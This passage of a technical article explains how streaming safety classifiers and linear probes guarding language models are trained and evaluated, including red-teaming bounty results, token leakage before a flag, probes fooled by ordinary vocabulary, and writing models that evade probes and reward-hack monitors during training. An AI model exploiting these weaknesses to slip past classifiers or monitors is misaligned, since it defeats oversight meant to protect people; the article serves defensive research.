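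During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, holds the probabilities of the 50 items close to those of the safety-trained model. Here the shallowness of safety training causes trouble again. When the customer's example is harmful, the safety-trained model has to read the harmful opening too, and its own tendency to refuse weakens. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in its predictions from a second reading, in which it sees the response without the question. If $z_{\text{full}}$ and $z_{\text{resp}}$ are the two lists of logits, the target is

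$$(1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}} + c_t\,z_{\text{resp}}$$

where $c_t$ is larger when the model in training seems less certain how to refuse, and shrinks later in the response.

They added the parts of the method one at a time while training on news classification with 10 per cent harmful examples. These are the percentages of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded:

| Constraint | Successful requests (%) |
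|---|---|
| All vocabulary items | 73.0 |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0 |
| Larger weights on the most important of them | 51.5 |
| Mixed-in predictions without the question | 10.5 |
| Less mixing later in the response | 13.5 |

Task accuracy stayed between 88.5 and 89.3 per cent throughout. Choosing the tokens helped, but correcting the reference model's predictions helped far more. STAR's loss has no such correction, so after a harmful opening its KL term can keep the model close to the reference model's harmful predictions.

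## Constitutional Classifiers++: learning token scores from labels on whole exchanges

A classifier that scores a response as the model writes it needs a score at every token, but most safety data have only one label per response. Qwen3Guard addresses this by sampling continuations, and FineHarm by labelling sentences and word classes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead changed the loss so that one label is enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training label covers a whole exchange, both the user's prompt and the model's response, but the trained classifier gives a new score after every token.

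### One opening, two endings

Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening. The first goes on to harmful content and has the label 1, while the second stays harmless and has the label 0. If training copies each label onto every token, the opening is labelled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other. The classifier sees only the text so far, so it has to give the opening the same score $q$ both times. The combined loss on each shared token is

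$$-\log q - \log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. The opening therefore ends up with a harm score of 50 per cent, although nothing in it is harmful. In GRPO, opposite pushes on a shared prefix can cancel and leave the writing model as it was, but here they settle on a wrong score.

The system's predecessor copied labels in this way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned a language model to predict the label $y$ of a complete output from each of its prefixes. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after token $t$, the loss is

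$$\lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

$L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which regularises training. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual classifier loss, which is $-\log p_t$ for label 1 and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for label 0.

A score of 50 per cent is wrong as a judgement of the text so far, though it fits the training data as a forecast. Developers collect harmful examples on purpose, so an opening that leads to harmful content in half of the training exchanges where it appears may hardly ever do so in real use.

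Sharma and colleagues modified the loss by gradually replacing $p_t$ with the highest score up to that token. This matches how the system works, because a decision to stop a response can't be reversed. It also increases the loss from false alarms, since one high score then counts at every later token. But it doesn't help with the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Those tokens have no higher score before them, so the loss still pushes their scores toward the label 1.

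### The probe and its loss

The new classifier is a linear probe, like the ones that gave a high harm score to a chef's "cooking weapons". It reads the internal numbers from all of Claude's layers. Its logit at token $t$ is $z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$, where $\psi_t$ is the combined list of those numbers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

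Two changes distinguish its training from the ordinary method. The first averages the logits over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −3, the token's own score is above 0.999, but the average logit is −2.3, which gives a score of only 0.09. An isolated alarming word therefore no longer flags the exchange. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the logits change from −3 to 2 where the harm begins, the average rises above 0 only at the tenth harmful token. In use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

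The second change weights each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ was 1. The weakest-link method for mathematics uses similar weights to combine predictions, whereas this method uses them to combine losses.

### How the weights spare a harmless opening

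Without the averaging, a harmful exchange of three tokens might have two harmless opening tokens with logits of −3 and a third token that completes the harm, with a logit of 2. The weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The losses on the three tokens are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.13, so the weighted loss is about 0.17, compared with 2.07 for an equal average. The probe scores the opening as harmless even though the exchange is labelled harmful, and this adds only about 0.04 to the weighted loss.

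Now add a harmless exchange with the same opening and a third logit of −3. Its three tokens have equal weights because none stands out. The table shows how strongly each exchange pushes the logit of one opening token, with the weights held fixed:

| Loss | Upward push from the harmful exchange | Downward push from the harmless exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.318 | 0.016 |
| Softmax-weighted | 0.006 | 0.016 |

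With an equal average, the upward push is 20 times as strong and raises the opening's score until the two pushes balance at 50 per cent. With the softmax weights, the downward push is stronger, so the opening's score stays low.

The same weights also increase the penalty for false alarms. For a harmless exchange with logits of −3, 2 and −3, the weighted loss is 2.10, compared with 0.74 for an equal average. The relative difference grows with length. With one logit of 2 among 99 of −3, the loss is 1.30 with the weights and only 0.07 without them. The larger penalty suits a streaming classifier, since one flag blocks everything after it. Weighting tokens by confidence in either direction would not work. In the harmful exchange, it would put 84 per cent of the weight on the confidently harmless opening and raise the loss to 2.59.

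This protection weakens when an opening appears in many more harmful exchanges than harmless ones. At a ratio of nine to one, the upward pushes on the opening's score total 0.057 against 0.016 downward, so training starts to raise the score. The upward pushes fall to 0.003 once the probe has learned to give the harmful ending a logit of 5, so the result depends heavily on whether it learns to recognise the ending first. Long openings also keep more of the weight. If 990 tokens with logits of −3 come before ten with logits of 2, the opening still has 40 per cent of the total.

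The loss contains no information about where the harm is. A harmful exchange has a loss of 0.17 whether its logits are 2, −3 and −3 or −3, −3 and 2. Blaming the opening raises the loss only when a harmless exchange begins the same way. For the classifier to learn to blame C in the A-B-C response, the training data would need harmless exchanges that stop after A and B. The data may include many such pairs, because Sharma and colleagues generated both harmful and harmless responses to each synthetic prompt. They don't report how often the two shared an opening.

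A linear probe can in principle detect a combination like A-B-C. Suppose Claude's internal state records, with a 1 or a 0, whether each of the three cold remedies has appeared. If the probe multiplies each number by 4, adds the results and subtracts 10, the logit is −6 after one remedy, −2 after two and 2 after all three. The score then passes 50 per cent only at C, wherever the remedies appear in the response. This works only if the state at C still contains information about A and B in a form that a weighted sum can use.

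### Evidence that the loss works

Cunningham and colleagues tested versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The version with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best, also beating the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used. Averaging over windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. The probe that used all layers and both changes let about 1.4 per cent of attacks through.

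These tests count an attack as blocked if the probe flags the exchange at any point, so they don't measure whether harmless openings get low scores. A reproduction by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group does. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares several training methods using the same data, the same language model and the same type of probe. The results below are average AUC values for telling harmful items from harmless ones:

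| Training method | Whole responses | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 97.4 | 92.3 |
| Softmax-weighted, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| SingProbe's variant | 98.9 | 94.8 |
| Kelp, an earlier streaming guard | 99.1 | 91.9 |

The softmax weights improved the token scores by 2.5 points. Kelp was best at judging whole responses but worst at scoring tokens. As with toxic comments, accurate judgments of the whole text don't guarantee accurate token scores.

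The token labels come from three test sets. One is FineHarm, whose labels the Ant Group team found noisy when they checked them by hand, so they built the other two. For these, a language model read longer and longer openings of each response, adding one sentence each time, and marked where the text first became unsafe. The smaller new set has 210 responses, which people then checked. Some turn harmful after a long safe passage, while others start with the same kind of passage and stay safe. On this set, the softmax weights raised the token score from 91.8 to 95.3.

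*SingProbe Technical Report* also criticises the softmax weights. Early in training, the probe's scores are mostly noise, so a token that scores high by chance gets a large weight. SingProbe therefore uses nearly equal weights until the scores have spread out. The problem is plausible, but fixing it raised the average token score only from 94.78 to 94.81.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss but changes the targets. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. Later rounds use the classifier's scores from the previous round. Each token's target moves towards the score's rise up to that token, divided by its total rise over the response. If the scores after A, B and C were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, starting from 0, the targets would move towards 0.11, 0.22 and 1.

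On one test set, copying the label in every round led to 137 false alarms and 10 missed responses, while the refined targets led to 38 false alarms and 31 misses. Sparing harmless openings therefore meant missing more harmful responses, although the overall F1 score rose from 87.7 to 93.6. The refined targets are the classifier's own guesses, so the improvement doesn't prove that it found the right tokens.

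Labelling only the last token would avoid blaming the opening, but *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a classifier trained this way may judge finished responses well and still fail to detect harm early. It therefore adds labels at random positions, using a second model to mark where the unsafe content begins. If that model finds no such point in an unsafe response, the sampled positions get the label 0 and only the last token gets 1. These labels reasonably describe a response that is harmful only as a whole.

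### Judging the response together with the prompt

The predecessor used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier could miss harm that was apparent only from the prompt, for example when the same reply could be about flour or poison. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. It judges the prompt first, then keeps judging the prompt and response together as the response grows.

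To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break them. Participants looked for a single strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, or 0.01871 per thousand, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand.

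The difference is less certain than it looks from the rates. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could be luck. The older system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the change of model matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

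Two later systems also judge whole exchanges, and their results support the same conclusion. Across all three systems, participants found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. But for the later tests, Anthropic raised the top rewards and gave participants sample questions, which should have helped them. It also stopped charging queries against their credits, which may have increased the number of queries per discovery.

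### The production system

The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the older design. The next version saved money by having a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the production system, the linear probe does the screening. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their logits:

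$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a harmless passage a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or a harm score of 33 per cent. The classifier's score can thus outweigh the probe's, and a false alarm from the probe usually adds only some extra computation. The two also tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them blocked more attacks than either did alone.

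| System | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refused traffic (%) | Cost relative to the older design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 0.01871 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.00878 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.00505 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The last system adds by far the least computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The system also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. Nobody found a strategy for getting all eight questions answered in the required detail. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find such strategies against the version with two classifiers in sequence, with considerable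 effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent was measured while the system ran in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original system, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The drop from the older design in the table is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less. The rate includes any justified refusals.

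### Does the flag come early enough?

A correct flag does little good if the reader has already seen most of the harmful content. Sharma and colleagues tested how often this happened with the 2025 system, using 10,000 responses to attacks. The classifiers blocked 96.7 per cent of the responses. The researchers cut each one caught by the response classifier at the token where it was flagged, and a language model compared the remaining text with an unguarded model's answer. It judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17 per cent of the 10,000 responses.

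This is reassuring, but the 10,000 attempts include those that the system blocked at the prompt, where there was no response to leak, so the rate among interrupted responses must be higher. A judge that compares fragments with complete answers may also overlook a fragment that contains one important detail. Errors elsewhere in the software can also leak text. In an earlier test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the exchange.

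Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar test for the new system, and they note that counting an attack as stopped if it is flagged at any point may underestimate how many attacks succeed. Their loss does little to train the probe to flag harm early. Suppose all 300 tokens of a response are harmful, but the probe gives the first 280 a logit of −3 and only the last 20 a logit of 2. The weighted loss is 0.38, compared with 2.85 if every token counted equally. A label on the whole exchange doesn't distinguish a harmless opening from a harmful one that the probe has failed to recognise, so the weights reduce the penalty for low scores in both cases.

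Because the label also covers the prompt, the probe may flag a dangerous request before the response has any content. Such an early flag is useful for blocking the request but doesn't show that the probe can locate harm in a response.

### Synthetic labels and a narrow subject

Much of the training data is synthetic. In the 2025 system, developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and language models produced examples of each. For the new probe, another classifier replaced the yes-or-no labels with numbers between 0 and 1, although the original labels worked about as well. With either kind of label, the probe can learn the labelling system's mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company report on a similar classifier for prompts, warns that synthetic prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which makes a classifier look more accurate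 than it is.

The published 2025 constitution also covers a narrow subject. It restricts the acquisition, production and use of certain dangerous chemicals, and permits ordinary chemistry and everything unrelated. Such topics have a distinctive vocabulary, so a probe could score well by recognising words. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a follow-up with co-authors from Anthropic, attributes such false alarms to probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens.

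Other researchers have found the same weakness in probes that detect harmful prompts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words reduced the AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means that in most pairs the probes scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one. Wang, Wei and colleagues also conclude in *False Sense of Security* that such probes learn surface patterns and transfer poorly to new data. Neither study tested Anthropic's probe, but both give reason to doubt that it would work as well on harms without a special vocabulary. The Tarn response, for example, suggests fraud through the order of four true sentences, and every word in it could come from an ordinary business report.

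### Probes as rewards for the writing model

Training the probe doesn't change Claude, so Claude is still just as likely to write responses that the system blocks. Penalising Claude based on the probe's scores could make those responses less likely, but Claude could also reduce the penalty without becoming safer, by changing the internal states that the probe reads.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies this problem with probes for harmfulness. With a fixed probe, the writing model's internal states crossed the probe's boundary within the first five training steps, and the probe stopped working. Refitting the probe to the changed states mattered most. During training, the refitted probes' direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. In one completion that was harmless on average, a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word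 "bomb", so a token-level penalty based on that probe would fall mainly on that word.

One such penalty is the hinge $\max(0, 1 + z_t)$, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes in a comparison of methods. For logits of −3, −3 and 2, it gives 0, 0 and 3, so the harmless opening would receive no penalty. The method that uses this hinge calculates updates through the same internal states that the probe reads, and refits the probe after every update.

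*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* instead proposes using the internal score as an ordinary reward. Training then makes high-scoring text less likely without directly adjusting the internal states that produce the score. In experiments where this score was the only reward, the original monitor still worked after training, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87, and the model answered more harmless questions than one trained with a rival method. But harmful responses fell by less, especially when the response began with words of agreement supplied in advance.

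How a probe's token scores become one reward also matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probe on the last token as the main reward for science answers, which it judged better than a probe on the average of all tokens did. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models evaded both kinds of probe as their responses grew longer during training. Scoring each token separately didn't work well either, because the scores were hard to combine over long responses. The researchers settled on a probe that weights tokens with a softmax and produces one score per response. The weighting kept the probe sensitive to a short bad passage in a long text, but a reward based on that score would again apply to the whole response.
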